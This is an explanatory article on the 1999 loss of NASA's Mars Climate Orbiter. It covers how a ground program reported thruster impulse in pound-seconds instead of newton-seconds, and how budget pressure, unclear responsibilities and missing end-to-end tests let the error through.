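# The Loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, and Who Was Responsible

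## The spacecraft and how it was steered

Mars Climate Orbiter was a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars on 23 September 1999 but never entered orbit. It fired its main engine on schedule to slow down, passed behind the planet about four minutes later, and sent no further signal. Within a week, engineers had traced the loss to ground software from the contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics. The software had reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds the specification required. The navigators' figures for those firings were therefore too small by a factor of 4.45, and over nine and a half months the spacecraft drifted away from the path they had calculated. NASA appointed a Mishap Board to investigate, and its *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) put the arrival about 170 kilometres lower than planned. The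 board concluded that the orbiter either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it into an orbit around the Sun.

One of the orbiter's two purposes was to study the weather on Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Arrival Press Kit* (1999) billed it as the first interplanetary weather satellite. A radiometer would measure temperature, dust and water vapour from the ground up to 80 kilometres, and a camera would photograph the whole planet every day. The scientists planned to observe a full cycle of seasons over one Martian year of 687 Earth days, from March 2000 to January 2002.

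The orbiter's other job, which came first, was to relay commands and data for a second spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander. The lander was due to touch down near the south pole on 3 December 1999, and the orbiter was to serve as its relay until the end of February. The lander could also communicate with Earth directly or through Mars Global Surveyor, an older NASA orbiter already at Mars. Still, the landing date meant that the new orbiter had to be in its working orbit by the beginning of December.

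Three organisations ran the mission. NASA Headquarters in Washington oversaw the Mars programme through its Office of Space Science. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. Lockheed Martin Astronautics of Denver built the spacecraft and operated it day to day.

### Reaction wheels and the push of sunlight

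At launch the orbiter weighed 629 kilograms, of which 291 were fuel. A single solar wing, 5.5 metres from tip to tip, stuck out from one side of the body and supplied power. The spacecraft had to hold its orientation, called its attitude, steady to keep the wing facing the Sun and an antenna facing the Earth.

It did this mostly with three reaction wheels, heavy flywheels turned by electric motors. When a motor speeds up a wheel, the spacecraft rotates the opposite way. When the motor slows the wheel, the spacecraft rotates back. NASA's *Chapter 11*, part of the agency's online introduction to space flight, describes this as trading angular momentum (roughly, the amount of spin) back and forth between the wheels and the vehicle. If an outside force twists the spacecraft, the wheels can take up the extra spin and keep the body still, but the spin stays on board.

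Sunlight is one such outside force. Light exerts a very slight pressure on whatever it hits. On a spacecraft with matching solar wings, the push on one wing balances the push on the other. The orbiter had nothing on the other side to balance its one wing, so sunlight twisted it steadily in the same direction, and the wheels had to turn faster and faster to hold it still. There is a limit to how fast a wheel can turn and still do its job. Before a wheel reaches that limit the spacecraft has to perform a desaturation firing, in which thrusters twist the body against the accumulated spin while the motor lets the wheel slow down. (The Hubble Space Telescope avoids thrusters by pulling against the Earth's magnetic field, which is no help on the way to Mars.)

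Engineers had at first planned to flip the spacecraft 180 degrees every day, so that the twist from sunlight on one day would cancel the twist from the day before. They dropped the flip after later studies indicated that the mission could do without it. As a result, according to NASA's Mishap Board, desaturation firings came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Mars Global Surveyor, the spacecraft the navigators knew best, had symmetrical wings.

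The frequent firings mattered mainly because a thruster on one side of a spacecraft pushes it as well as turning it. Two thrusters of equal strength firing in exactly opposite directions would cancel the push and only turn the spacecraft. On the orbiter the forces did not cancel, so every desaturation firing pushed it slightly off its path.

### Impulse, and two ways to write it down

The size of the nudge depends on how hard the thruster pushes and for how long. The product of the two is the impulse:

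impulse = force × time

Dividing the impulse by the mass of the spacecraft gives the change in its velocity, which engineers write as Δv ("delta-v"):

Δv = impulse ÷ mass

The orbiter's four smallest thrusters each produced 0.9 newtons, about the weight of a small apple. If one of them fired for two seconds, it would deliver an impulse of 1.8 newton-seconds and change the velocity of the 629-kilogram spacecraft by 2.9 millimetres per second. That is tiny compared with the speed of an interplanetary spacecraft, but nothing in space would cancel the change. Ignoring gravity, after a hundred days the spacecraft would be about 25 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been.

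The difference between a dimension and a unit helps explain what went wrong on the ground. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, and a unit is an agreed amount of that quantity. The dimension here is impulse, which is force multiplied by time. It can be measured in newton-seconds or pound-seconds, just as length can be measured in metres or feet. One pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, so the firing in the example has an impulse of 1.8 newton-seconds, which is the same as 0.40 pound-seconds.

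If the number is sent without its unit, a navigator who receives "0.40" may take it for newton-seconds and calculate a change in velocity of 0.64 millimetres per second instead of 2.9. Over a hundred days, the difference of 2.2 millimetres per second would put the spacecraft about 19 kilometres from its calculated position. Checking the dimension would not expose the mistake, because both units measure impulse.

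The ground software's figures for the thruster firings were too small. A pound-second is larger than a newton-second, so the same push is a smaller number in pound-seconds, and NASA's Mishap Board found that the navigation software underestimated the effect of each firing. Retellings sometimes get the direction of the error backwards. *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for NASA's own safety training, describes the ground software as "increasing figures by a factor of 4.45".

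### Finding a spacecraft nobody can see

Navigators cannot see a spacecraft on its way to Mars, so they have to work out its position from radio signals. This process, called orbit determination, is much more accurate in some directions than in others.

The two routine tracking measurements are Doppler shift and ranging. Doppler shift is the change in a signal's frequency when its source is moving, the same effect that lowers the pitch of a siren as an ambulance drives away. It gives the spacecraft's speed directly toward or away from the Earth. In ranging, a ground station sends a coded pulse, the spacecraft returns it, and the round-trip time gives the distance. The station corrects for the delay inside the spacecraft's electronics, which engineers measure before launch.

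Neither measurement directly shows motion across the line of sight, and the angle at which the ground antenna points is too imprecise to help much. NASA's *Chapter 13*, on navigation, puts the accuracy of those angles at thousandths of a degree. When the orbiter arrived, Mars was 196 million kilometres from the Earth. At that range a thousandth of a degree is about 3,400 kilometres, or half the width of Mars.

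So navigators infer the sideways motion with a model of the forces on the spacecraft, including the gravity of the Sun and planets, the pressure of sunlight, and every thruster firing. From a starting position and velocity, the software calculates the path those forces would produce, then the Doppler and range readings that ground stations should get from a spacecraft on that path. The navigators compare these predictions with the actual readings and adjust the model to shrink the differences, called residuals. They repeat the process until the fit is good.

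This works well because the laws of physics limit the paths a spacecraft can take, and few of those paths will match all the readings from weeks or months of tracking by several stations. The Earth's rotation also helps. It moves each antenna, which adds a daily pattern to the Doppler data that depends on the spacecraft's position in the sky. Navigators can use this pattern to determine the east–west position fairly accurately. The north–south position is less accurate, particularly when the spacecraft is near the celestial equator, the projection of the Earth's equator onto the sky.

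The method relies on the force model being right. If the model has the wrong size for a firing that pushes the spacecraft along the line to Earth, the Doppler data will show the error almost at once. Doppler data barely register a sideways push, so an error in modeling one shows up only gradually, through its effect on the later path. In the meantime, the fit may partly compensate for the error by adjusting something else, such as the assumed pressure of sunlight.

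Most of the thrust in the orbiter's desaturation firings was perpendicular to the line of sight from Earth, so the navigators could directly observe only a small part of it. NASA's Mishap Board also found that most of the thrust was perpendicular to the direction of flight. Thrust in that direction shifts the path sideways, which can bring a spacecraft aimed just past the edge of a planet dangerously close to it.

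Other methods measure sideways position more directly. In one, two antennas on different continents record the spacecraft's signal at the same moment, then both turn to a quasar, a distant radio source whose position in the sky astronomers know very precisely. Comparing the recordings gives the angle between the spacecraft and the quasar. Another method is to track two spacecraft near Mars one after the other, so that errors common to both mostly cancel. JPL planned to do this for Mars Polar Lander, using an orbiter at Mars as the reference point.

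The navigation plan for Mars Climate Orbiter relied entirely on tracking one spacecraft from Earth. The Mishap Board judged in its second report, NASA (2000), that this carried considerable risk for a mission that had to enter orbit around another planet, because unobserved pushes could add up over the long flight. The criticism seems fair even apart from the units error, since a leaking valve or a poorly calibrated thruster could have caused the same kind of drift.

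When a spacecraft's estimated path differs from the planned one, the navigators calculate the change in velocity needed to bring the two back together, and the spacecraft's engineers turn that into commands for the thrusters. The orbiter made four such corrections on its way to Mars, the last on 15 September 1999, eight days before arrival. Because each correction is based on the estimated path, a spacecraft can carry it out perfectly and still end up in the wrong place if the estimate is wrong.

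### Arriving at Mars

A spacecraft arriving at Mars from Earth is moving too fast for the planet's gravity to hold, so unless it slows down it will fly past and continue around the Sun. The orbiter was to approach at 5.5 kilometres per second and fire its 640-newton main engine for 16 to 17 minutes, a manoeuvre called orbit insertion. Radio signals took almost eleven minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody on Earth could steer the spacecraft during the burn. The flight team planned to transmit the commands three days ahead and let the onboard computer carry them out.

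The burn would leave the orbiter on a long, narrow loop that took 12 to 17 hours to complete. The mission needed a circular orbit 421 kilometres up that took two hours. To get from one to the other mostly without burning fuel, the planners chose aerobraking, in which a spacecraft dips into the top of the atmosphere on every loop and lets drag slow it down. Each dip lowers the far end of the loop, and the orbit gradually becomes rounder. NASA had tried this at Venus with its Magellan spacecraft and then used it at Mars with Mars Global Surveyor. For the new orbiter, NASA's press kit gives about 200 passes over 44 days, from late September to 10 November. (The safety case study from NASA says two weeks, which doesn't match the plan published at the time.)

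The lowest point of each loop is the periapsis, given here as a height above the surface. The air thickens steeply at lower heights, which increases both drag and heating. For aerobraking, the periapsis must be low enough for drag to slow the spacecraft effectively, but not so low that the spacecraft could overheat or be torn apart. The plan was to wait until the orbiter was safely in orbit, then lower the periapsis in stages to about 100 kilometres and hold it near the right height with small thruster firings at the far end of the loop.

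The navigators aimed for a periapsis of 226 kilometres on the first pass, during the insertion burn. NASA's Mishap Board gives 80 kilometres as the lowest the orbiter could have survived, so the plan left a margin of 146 kilometres after a journey of 669 million kilometres. When the navigators recalculated the path after the loss, using corrected thruster figures, they got a periapsis of 57 kilometres.

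## The budget and the division of work, 1993 to 1998

NASA started the Mars Surveyor programme in 1993, the year it lost its previous Mars orbiter, Mars Observer. It planned to send two small missions at each launch opportunity, roughly every two years. JPL's *NASA Continues To Explore Mars In 1995* (1994) put the spending limit for the whole programme at about $100 million a year. It also described an orbiter and a lander for 1998, to fly on a rocket about half the size and cost of the Delta that would carry Mars Global Surveyor. NASA had therefore limited the money and the rocket for the 1998 orbiter, Mars Climate Orbiter, before anyone had designed it.

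### Faster, Better, Cheaper

These limits followed from a policy called Faster, Better, Cheaper. Daniel Goldin became NASA's Administrator in 1992 and presented the idea to JPL's staff about two months later, asking, "How can we do everything better, faster, cheaper, without compromising safety?" NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Report* (2000) quotes Goldin and interprets "safety" as the success of the mission. A panel chaired by Thomas Young, called the Young team here, reviewed the Mars programme and wrote the report after both 1998 missions had failed.

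The Young team looked for an official definition of Faster, Better, Cheaper, found none, and wrote its own. In its version, NASA would fly smaller spacecraft more often, so that a single failure would cost less and NASA could apply the lessons of each mission to the next. Project teams would save time by cutting redundant work, and would accept the risks of new technology where the likely return justified them. They would also keep established safeguards, such as independent reviews and testing equipment the way it would be flown. Project managers in the 1990s had no such definition, so each decided which risks were acceptable and which safeguards to keep.

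The policy also changed JPL, which went from running two large projects at a time to more than a dozen small ones over about three years, according to NASA's Young team. Many of its experienced project managers retired in the same period. Their replacements were capable but new to the job, and had little mentoring.

NASA was also changing how it supervised contractors, moving from what it called "oversight" to "insight". Under oversight, government engineers followed every task the contractor performed. With insight, the contractor checked its own daily work and NASA kept informed mainly through reviews. NASA's Mishap Board wrote that the agency devoted far fewer resources to monitoring contracts after the change. Insight can work, but it depends heavily on the reviews because the agency sees little else.

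### The contract with Lockheed Martin

In March 1995, after a two-month competition, JPL chose Lockheed Martin to build both 1998 spacecraft. JPL's *Lockheed Martin Astronautics to Build Mars '98 Spacecraft* (1995) estimated the contract's value at $92.2 million. JPL's director, Edward Stone, said the company would have to develop and operate two spacecraft with the funding previously allocated for one.

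Lockheed Martin offered to put some of its own money into the work. It also agreed to give up all its award fees, the extra payments a contractor can earn for good performance, if either spacecraft failed at Mars. John McNamee, JPL's project manager, took this as a sign of the company's commitment to success. The announcement did not say how large the fees were.

The fee term gave Lockheed Martin a strong reason to want both missions to work. But a fee that depends on the final result does little to help find a small mistake along the way, because a company can't respond to a mistake it doesn't know about. NASA paid Caltech differently for running JPL, with an annual fee based on a yearly evaluation. NASA's Young team concluded that this arrangement had no effect on the success of the missions.

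The parties agreed on a price before they knew exactly which instruments the spacecraft would carry. NASA announced its choice in October 1995, seven months after the contract award, in JPL's *Science Instruments Selected for 1998 Mars Missions* (1995). The Young team later listed growth in the science payload among the reasons the project had so little in reserve.

### Who did what

NASA's Mishap Board set out the duties of the two organisations before and after launch:

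| | Lockheed Martin | JPL |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Design and build both spacecraft; lead their integration and testing; support the launches | Project management; management of spacecraft and instrument development; system engineering; mission and navigation design; operations and ground data systems; mission assurance |
| Flight | Monitor the health of the spacecraft; write their command sequences; send commands and follow the spacecraft in real time from Denver | Project and mission management; system engineering; quality assurance; upkeep of the ground data system; navigation; mission planning; integration of command sequences |

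System engineering means making sure that parts built by different groups work together. Mission assurance means checking, somewhat independently of the project's managers, that a team meets its requirements and follows its own procedures. The ground data system consists of the computers and programs on Earth that handle a spacecraft's data.

The division of work is much clearer for the spacecraft, which Lockheed Martin designed, built and operated, than for the ground software. JPL was responsible for developing the ground data system and assigned the work to its operations project, with Lockheed Martin supporting the parts that concerned spacecraft testing and operations. The interface specification for the desaturation file was also an operations project document. The small-forces program therefore did not belong clearly to either organisation. It processed data about Lockheed Martin's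 thrusters for navigators at JPL, under a specification from a JPL-led project.

JPL also formally managed the development of the spacecraft, but with few people. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000) describes a team of about ten technical and management staff, helped by part-time consultants and some JPL specialists. Lockheed Martin's own managers supervised the daily technical work. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, and a few worked 80. In many key technical areas, one person worked alone, with no colleague who knew the work well enough to notice a mistake.

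The reviews were also weaker than usual. JPL normally appointed an expert from outside the project to chair the review of each subsystem, such as propulsion, but on this project the flight system manager chaired them all. When reviewers raised a concern, the project usually accepted Lockheed Martin's answer without an independent technical check. These findings come from an inquiry into the lander, but the same project, Mars '98, developed both spacecraft with the same contractor.

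NASA's Mishap Board found "virtually no" JPL oversight of Lockheed Martin's subsystem development for the orbiter. To save money, the project's managers had chosen not to involve JPL's technical divisions fully, so the laboratory's specialists in propulsion, attitude control, navigation and flight software had little to do with the mission. The board wanted rigorous reviews of the contractor's work, not a return to NASA watching every task. In its view the orbiter never had such reviews, which left NASA with little insight into the project.

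### What the project cost

The Young team compared the cost of Mars '98 with that of Mars Pathfinder, a lander that reached Mars in July 1997 with a small rover. Pathfinder was the obvious comparison because it was the first Mars mission run fully under Faster, Better, Cheaper, and it had succeeded. The figures in NASA's report are in millions of 1999 dollars and leave out launch and flight operations:

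| Element | Pathfinder | Mars '98 (orbiter and lander) |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 134 | 133 |
| Scientific instruments and related work | 14 | 37 |
| Rover | 25 | none |
| Management of the project | 11 | 5 |
| Mission engineering and preparation for operations | 10 | 6 |
| Everything else | 2 | 7 |
| **Total** | **196** | **188** |

Mars '98 spent about as much on two spacecraft as Pathfinder had spent on one, and more than twice as much on science. It offset much of the extra spending by having no rover and by spending about half as much on management and on mission engineering. Mission engineering spending was lower even though it included preparation for flight operations, which Mars '98 had to do for two spacecraft.

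After allowing for what the orbiter and lander could share, the Young team estimated that the project was underfunded by at least 30 percent. The shortfall was about $81 million if that means 30 percent of the roughly $269 million the project would have needed, or about $56 million if it means 30 percent of the actual budget. The estimate is rough because it rests largely on a comparison with one other mission, but a second comparison also suggests that the project was underfunded. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) valued Mars Global Surveyor, a single orbiter, at about $250 million, including the hardware and software it inherited from Mars Observer.

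NASA's website for the project, *Mars Climate Orbiter & Mars Polar Lander*, advertised "two missions whose total price tag is about the same as Mars Pathfinder". The website of Malin Space Science Systems likewise listed a significantly smaller management staff among the features of Mars Global Surveyor, a mission that went very well. A small staff evidently did not make a mission fail by itself, but Mars Global Surveyor also had an experienced project manager, adequate reserves and people who stayed with the spacecraft from development into flight.

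Two other figures often appear as the cost of the loss, $125 million and about $328 million. The larger one includes both the orbiter and the lander, which was still on its way to Mars when the orbiter disappeared. Solar Views' *NASA Mars Orbiter* gives $193.1 million for development, $91.7 million for launch and $42.8 million for operations across the Mars '98 programme, a total of $327.6 million.

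The smaller figure refers to the orbiter alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* called it a "$125-million" spacecraft, and Windows to the Universe, an educational website, used the same number. It is unclear which costs this includes. The figure falls between half of the development cost, about $97 million, and half of the programme's total, about $164 million, so it is plausible for one of two spacecraft.

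### Why only risk could change

Managers of a Mars mission can't move the launch date by more than a few weeks, because the planets are in suitable positions for about a month and the next opportunity comes about 26 months later. The rocket limits how much the spacecraft can weigh, and the scientific instruments determine what it must be able to do. On Mars '98 the managers treated the cost as fixed too.

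NASA's Young team argued that when a project's schedule, rocket, science and cost are all fixed, only its margins and risk can vary. A margin is a reserve, such as spare money, time or weight, that a manager can use when something goes wrong. Mars '98 had very little margin from the start, so extra work in one area tended to mean less checking in another. The team attributed shortcomings in analysis, testing and flight preparation to this lack of margin. The small-forces program was among the items that did not get a proper end-to-end test.

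Flexibility helped Deep Space 1, another JPL mission of the same period that also started with inadequate margins. It was testing new technology, including an ion engine, and did not have to launch in time to reach a particular planet. When development ran into trouble, its managers postponed the launch by several months and dropped some requirements, and the mission succeeded.

Mars '98 could not launch later without missing its opportunity. The other constraints changed slightly, but not always in ways that helped. NASA had planned to use a new small rocket called Med-Lite, and the spacecraft eventually flew on a version of the Delta II. The Young team noted "some relief" on the launch vehicle, but also that the science had grown.

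The cost may have been less fixed than JPL believed. According to NASA's Young team, Headquarters thought it was setting out objectives and constraints that both sides accepted, but JPL's managers took them as orders they could not negotiate. The managers were afraid of losing business and wanted to keep their customer happy, so they expressed support for the programme without adequately explaining the risks, and Headquarters took this as agreement.

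The Young team also found that Headquarters held rigidly to unrealistic constraints and did not seem receptive to bad news, so JPL's managers may well have been right to expect a refusal. Lockheed Martin's aggressive bid had also made the budget look more workable than it was.

Changes in who ran the programme made a frank conversation harder. In 1996 Goldin moved its management from Headquarters to JPL. After that JPL had no single contact in Washington for Mars. Its programme manager dealt with one division while planning a mission, another while building it and a third while flying it. In August of that year, NASA's announcement about a Martian meteorite, which some scientists thought held traces of ancient life, drew wide public interest. Headquarters told JPL to plan for eventual human exploration as well, and interest grew in bringing samples back to Earth sooner. JPL's programme managers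 dealt with all this while Lockheed Martin was building the two spacecraft.

### The handover at launch

On most JPL missions, one project manager was responsible from the first plans to the end of the flight. But in March 1996 the Mars programme set up a separate operations project to fly all its spacecraft, which was cheaper than giving each mission its own flight team. The Mars '98 development manager was therefore responsible for each spacecraft only until launch, when the operations project took over. The orbiter launched on 11 December 1998 and the lander on 3 January 1999.

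NASA's Mishap Board found that the plan had not provided for a careful handover. Few JPL staff moved from development to operations with the orbiter, and none of its navigators did, although the lander's development navigator did. The operations navigators joined shortly before launch. They had not attended the main design reviews or helped test the ground software, and they inherited their navigation plan. They expected the orbiter to behave much like Mars Global Surveyor, and nobody told them that engineers had dropped the daily flip meant to limit the build-up of spin.

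The operations project was also busy flying Mars Global Surveyor, whose damaged solar panel had delayed its aerobraking and created unplanned work. The Mishap Board counted three missions in flight at once, while NASA's Young team counted four by including Stardust, a mission to collect dust from a comet. They may have been counting different teams' workloads, since Lockheed Martin's operators in Denver were also flying Stardust. Navigating Mars Climate Orbiter was the job of the head of the navigation team, who had other missions to look after, and a single navigator assigned to the orbiter.

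The operations project also had no mission systems engineer to connect the people who understood the spacecraft with those who ran the ground systems and navigation. It lacked a mission assurance manager too, who the Mishap Board thought could have checked whether the desaturation file met its interface specification and made sure the team followed up its anomaly reports.

JPL had kept both of these roles, system engineering and quality assurance, for itself during the flight, but left the operations project without the staff to do them properly. Tight money partly explains this, since NASA's Mishap Board found that the Mars programme had given the operations project more work while cutting its staff and funding, and that the project had not objected. But two salaries would have been a small part of the $42.8 million operations budget.

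When the board asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated. One said that the flight operations manager was acting like a mission manager but did not have the title. The operations project also had several other vacancies and a change of top management in the months before the orbiter reached Mars. Managers told the board that they planned to appoint a mission assurance manager for the lander, but the post was still empty on 22 October 1999, a month after the orbiter was lost and six weeks before the lander was due to arrive.

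## How the program came to report pound-seconds

About a week after the orbiter disappeared, JPL knew that a ground file had held the wrong units. "When it was introduced and how it was introduced we don't know yet," Thomas Gavin, deputy director of the JPL directorate responsible for the Mars programme, told the Los Angeles Times. The fullest explanation came from the developers' side in 2001, in a paper by Euler, Jolly and Curtis. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson quotes its key passage in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. According to the paper, programmers adapted an older program that had produced the right units, and dropped the conversion without noticing that it was there.

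### From the thruster to the navigators

After each desaturation firing, the spacecraft sent data about it to Earth in its telemetry, the stream of readings a spacecraft transmits about itself. A ground program called SM_FORCES, the small-forces program, used the telemetry to calculate how hard the thrusters had pushed. It wrote the results to the desaturation file, which the investigation reports call the AMD file, for Angular Momentum Desaturation. The navigators' software at JPL used the file to help model the forces on the spacecraft.

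The program estimated the push from how long each thruster had fired and the manufacturer's model of the thruster's performance. The main quantity in the model was the "impulse bit", the impulse a thruster delivers in a short pulse. The Software Interface Specification set the format and units of the desaturation file. It required the impulse bit in newton-seconds, but the program reported it in pound-seconds. The navigators assumed that the file met the specification, so their software treated every figure as newton-seconds.

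The spacecraft also did this calculation itself for every firing. NASA's Mishap Board found that the onboard software used metric units and was correct, and that the mistake occurred only on the ground. The spacecraft transmitted its own velocity figures, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

The table shows what happens at each step when one of the 0.9-newton thrusters fires for one second, assuming the spacecraft still has its launch mass of 629 kilograms.

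| Step | If the file meets the specification | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thruster fires | 0.9 newtons for 1 second | 0.9 newtons for 1 second |
| Spacecraft calculates the impulse | 0.9 newton-seconds | 0.9 newton-seconds |
| Small-forces program writes the file | 0.9 (newton-seconds) | 0.202 (pound-seconds) |
| Navigation software reads the file | 0.9 newton-seconds | 0.202 newton-seconds |
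| Calculated change in speed | 1.43 mm/s | 0.32 mm/s |

The navigators' model leaves out 78 percent of the push.

The number 0.202 does not look suspicious, because a correct file would contain the same number for a firing of a little under a quarter of a second. The program also understated every firing by the same factor, so longer firings still produced larger numbers.

Programmers can guard against bad data with a reasonableness check, which rejects any value outside a plausible range. Leveson writes that software engineers almost never learn such principles of safe design, and that the accident reports do not say whether the orbiter's software included any. To catch this error, someone would have had to work out the expected impulse in newton-seconds and set limits much tighter than a factor of 4.45.

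### What the retellings get wrong

One popular version of the story wrongly says that the confusion over units made an engine fire too hard. *Two NASA failures*, a page of course material from the University of Washington, tells it this way. *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, a 1999 CNN story, says that Lockheed Martin's engineers supplied "navigation commands" for the thrusters in English units. Even NASA's safety case study mistakenly says in one sentence that the difference in units increased the thruster force in each firing.

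The desaturation file described thruster firings that had already happened, using data sent from the spacecraft to the ground, so a wrong number in it could not make a thruster push harder. The errors did affect later course corrections, because navigators used the file to estimate the spacecraft's path, but the engines worked properly.

The specification allowed only newton-seconds, so any conversion had to take place inside the small-forces program, before the file reached JPL. If the navigators had routinely multiplied the figures by 4.45, they would have made a correct file wrong. The version in which they forgot to convert the figures is therefore mistaken. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* probably encouraged it. In the text SpaceDaily carried, the announcement said that one team had used English units while the other used metric. That is true, but it suggests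 that each team could choose its own units and that someone between them should have converted the figures.

The space journalist James Oberg raised a more serious challenge in IEEE Spectrum in December 1999, claiming that JPL had never specified the units. If he was right, the contractor did not violate any requirement on units. Leveson reports the claim alongside the other accounts and points out that specifications are often incomplete or late.

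But the evidence against Oberg's claim is strong. NASA's Mishap Board cites the specification and its units. Euler, Jolly and Curtis also state that it required SI (metric) units, although they wrote from the developers' side, which had the least to gain from admitting this. They add that the specification was inherited from Mars Global Surveyor, so it is unlikely to have arrived too late for the orbiter's programmers to use.

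### The lost conversion

The small-forces program also came from Mars Global Surveyor. Both spacecraft had thrusters from the same manufacturer, which supplied their performance equations in English units. The Mars Global Surveyor programmers had correctly included the factor of 4.45 needed to convert pound-seconds to newton-seconds.

The orbiter used thrusters of a different size, so its programmers replaced the old equation with a new one from the manufacturer. The old equation had contained the conversion, which the developers described as "buried in the equation". No clear comment in the code marked it, and the team did not recognise it from reading the line, so the programmers removed it along with the old equation.

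An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Say a manufacturer's equation gives 0.5 pound-seconds of impulse for every second a thruster fires. A programmer who needs newton-seconds could write:

impulse = 4.45 × 0.5 × time

Or the programmer could do the multiplication in advance and write:

impulse = 2.225 × time

Both lines give the same answer, but the second combines the conversion factor with the thruster's output in a single number that looks like a property of the thruster. If a later programmer updates the code for a new thruster that delivers 0.2 pound-seconds per second, the obvious edit is to replace 2.225 with 0.2. The program will still run, but its output will be in pound-seconds. The real equation was presumably more complicated, which would have made the factor harder to spot.

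The program's history also made managers less careful. According to Leveson, technical management accepted the argument that the software was "just like MGS" (Mars Global Surveyor) and did not look closely at the details. The argument may have been true of most of the program, but the equation, which determined the units, had changed.

Leveson argues that software's good record in one system is very little evidence that it will be safe in another, because its designers made their decisions for different circumstances. She draws a comparison with Ariane 5, a European rocket that exploded on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal velocity always fitted into a 16-bit number. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number overflowed and the guidance computers shut down.

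The Ariane engineers reused old code unchanged in a new rocket, while the orbiter's programmers changed old code and lost knowledge that the original programmers had. Leveson's advice for both cases is that programmers should write down the assumptions behind their code, and engineers should analyse what reused or altered software will do in the whole system. For the orbiter, a one-line comment next to the conversion might have been enough to prevent the mistake.

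Leveson also asks why the programmers had to depend on the old code. A project normally has a requirements specification that describes the calculations a program must perform. She concludes that either the small-forces program had no such document or the engineers did not consult it when they made the change.

### Why the checks missed it

Gavin called the loss "an end-to-end process problem" in the CNN story and said that a single error like this should not have destroyed the spacecraft. NASA's Mishap Board agreed. Mistakes happen on every spacecraft project, so projects need ways to catch them. Several kinds of checks could have exposed this one before launch.

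#### Training and experience

Some of the developers were new and inexperienced. NASA's Mishap Board found in its second report that they had too little training and that the team lacked experienced specialists to mentor them. The board called this inexperience a key factor in the units error. In its first report, it had found that the small-forces team needed more training in how to develop ground software and in why it had to follow the interface specification.

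It is hard to judge how much difference better training would have made. Leveson criticises the board for including little about how the team developed the software, and says the report seems to blame the programmers. Even an experienced programmer could have overlooked an unmarked conversion factor. But a programmer in the habit of checking the specification would have seen that the file needed newton-seconds, and had a reason to ask which units the new equation used.

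#### Mission-critical software and code review

Nobody had identified the small-forces program as mission-critical, the term for software whose failure could cause the loss of the mission, even though the navigators needed its output to know where the spacecraft was going. This is perhaps understandable, because the program ran on Earth, sent no commands to the spacecraft and dealt with tiny changes in speed.

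Classifying software as mission-critical brings other checks with it. According to NASA's *Deficiencies in Mission Critical Software Development for Mars Climate Orbiter (1999)* (2000), entry 0740 in the agency's collection of lessons from past projects, staff must take part in the major design reviews and the walkthroughs, and must help review the results of acceptance tests. Failing to classify one program could therefore weaken several safeguards at once. The Mishap Board thought a rigorous definition of mission-critical software might have eliminated the error, because the program would then have received the right level of review.

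In a walkthrough, a programmer takes colleagues through the code step by step. NASA's lesson recommends training people to do walkthroughs and checking that every parameter's units are consistent. It is unclear whether the small-forces program ever had a walkthrough. Leveson found no mention of software reviews or software quality assurance in the board's report.

A walkthrough might not have caught the error. Reviewers who compared the new equation with the manufacturer's document would have found that they matched. To notice the problem, they would also have needed the interface specification or a navigator who knew what the file was for. The board later recommended that the users of Mars Polar Lander's ground software sign off on it.

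#### Testing against the specification

The program did go through formal acceptance testing, in which testers compared its output with expected answers they had calculated by hand. According to the developers' paper, the hand-calculated figures contained the same error as the file.

The testers presumably used the same manufacturer's equation for their hand calculation. For the one-second firing in the table, both the program and the hand calculation would give 0.202, so the program would pass. A test like this can show that a program carries out an equation correctly, but not that the equation gives the units the file needs.

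To test the program against the specification, the testers would have had to start from the required unit, newton-seconds, and calculate an expected value of 0.9. The mismatch would then have been obvious. NASA's Mishap Board found that the small-forces team had not properly used the specification in either development or testing. Easterbrook's (2001) University of Toronto lecture slides also list the failure to use the specification in unit testing, where programmers test a piece of software on its own.

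The board's second report says that later verification of the navigation algorithms at the system level also missed the error, "though there was evidence of the anomaly". If someone had pursued that evidence, they might have found the error despite the weakness of the earlier test.

#### Independent verification

A project can also ask a separate group for independent verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its specification (verification) and does the job its users need (validation). NASA's Mishap Board wrote that it was "not clear" whether anyone had done this for the orbiter's ground software, and in its second report it called the work inadequate. The board also found that the project had either not finished checking certain connections between ground systems or had not checked them rigorously enough.

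An independent review of the small-forces program could have missed the error if the reviewers had relied on the hand-calculated answers. Reviewers missed an error in a similar way on a Titan rocket launched in April 1999, while the orbiter was on its way to Mars. The rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in the flight software. Lockheed Martin had designed and tested the constants, and the Titan programme had independent verification. But Leveson recounts that the reviewers used default values instead of the constants loaded for the flight, so they never tested the wrong one.

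#### The end-to-end test

The most direct check would have been to run a firing of known size through the small-forces program, have JPL's navigation software read the resulting desaturation file, and compare the change in speed it calculated with the change the firing should have produced. For the one-second firing, the testers would have expected 1.43 millimetres per second and got 0.32. The spacecraft's own software could have supplied the correct figure, since it did the same calculation in metric units.

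NASA's Mishap Board wrote that end-to-end testing of the small-forces program "did not appear to be accomplished". Easterbrook says more firmly that an end-to-end test of the ground software was never completed.

The test would have required Lockheed Martin and JPL to work together, because each had only part of the software. Leveson quotes a complaint in the board's findings about 20-year-old trajectory code that nobody outside JPL could run, see or verify. If that code processed the desaturation file, Lockheed Martin could not have run the full test without JPL. JPL's operations navigators took no part in testing the ground software.

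Connections between programs deserve this attention because serious errors often occur there. Leveson cites a study by Lutz of 387 software errors found in testing the earlier Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came most often from written requirements that differed from what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system. The small-forces error was closer to the second kind, since the written requirement was right and the program's output did not match it.

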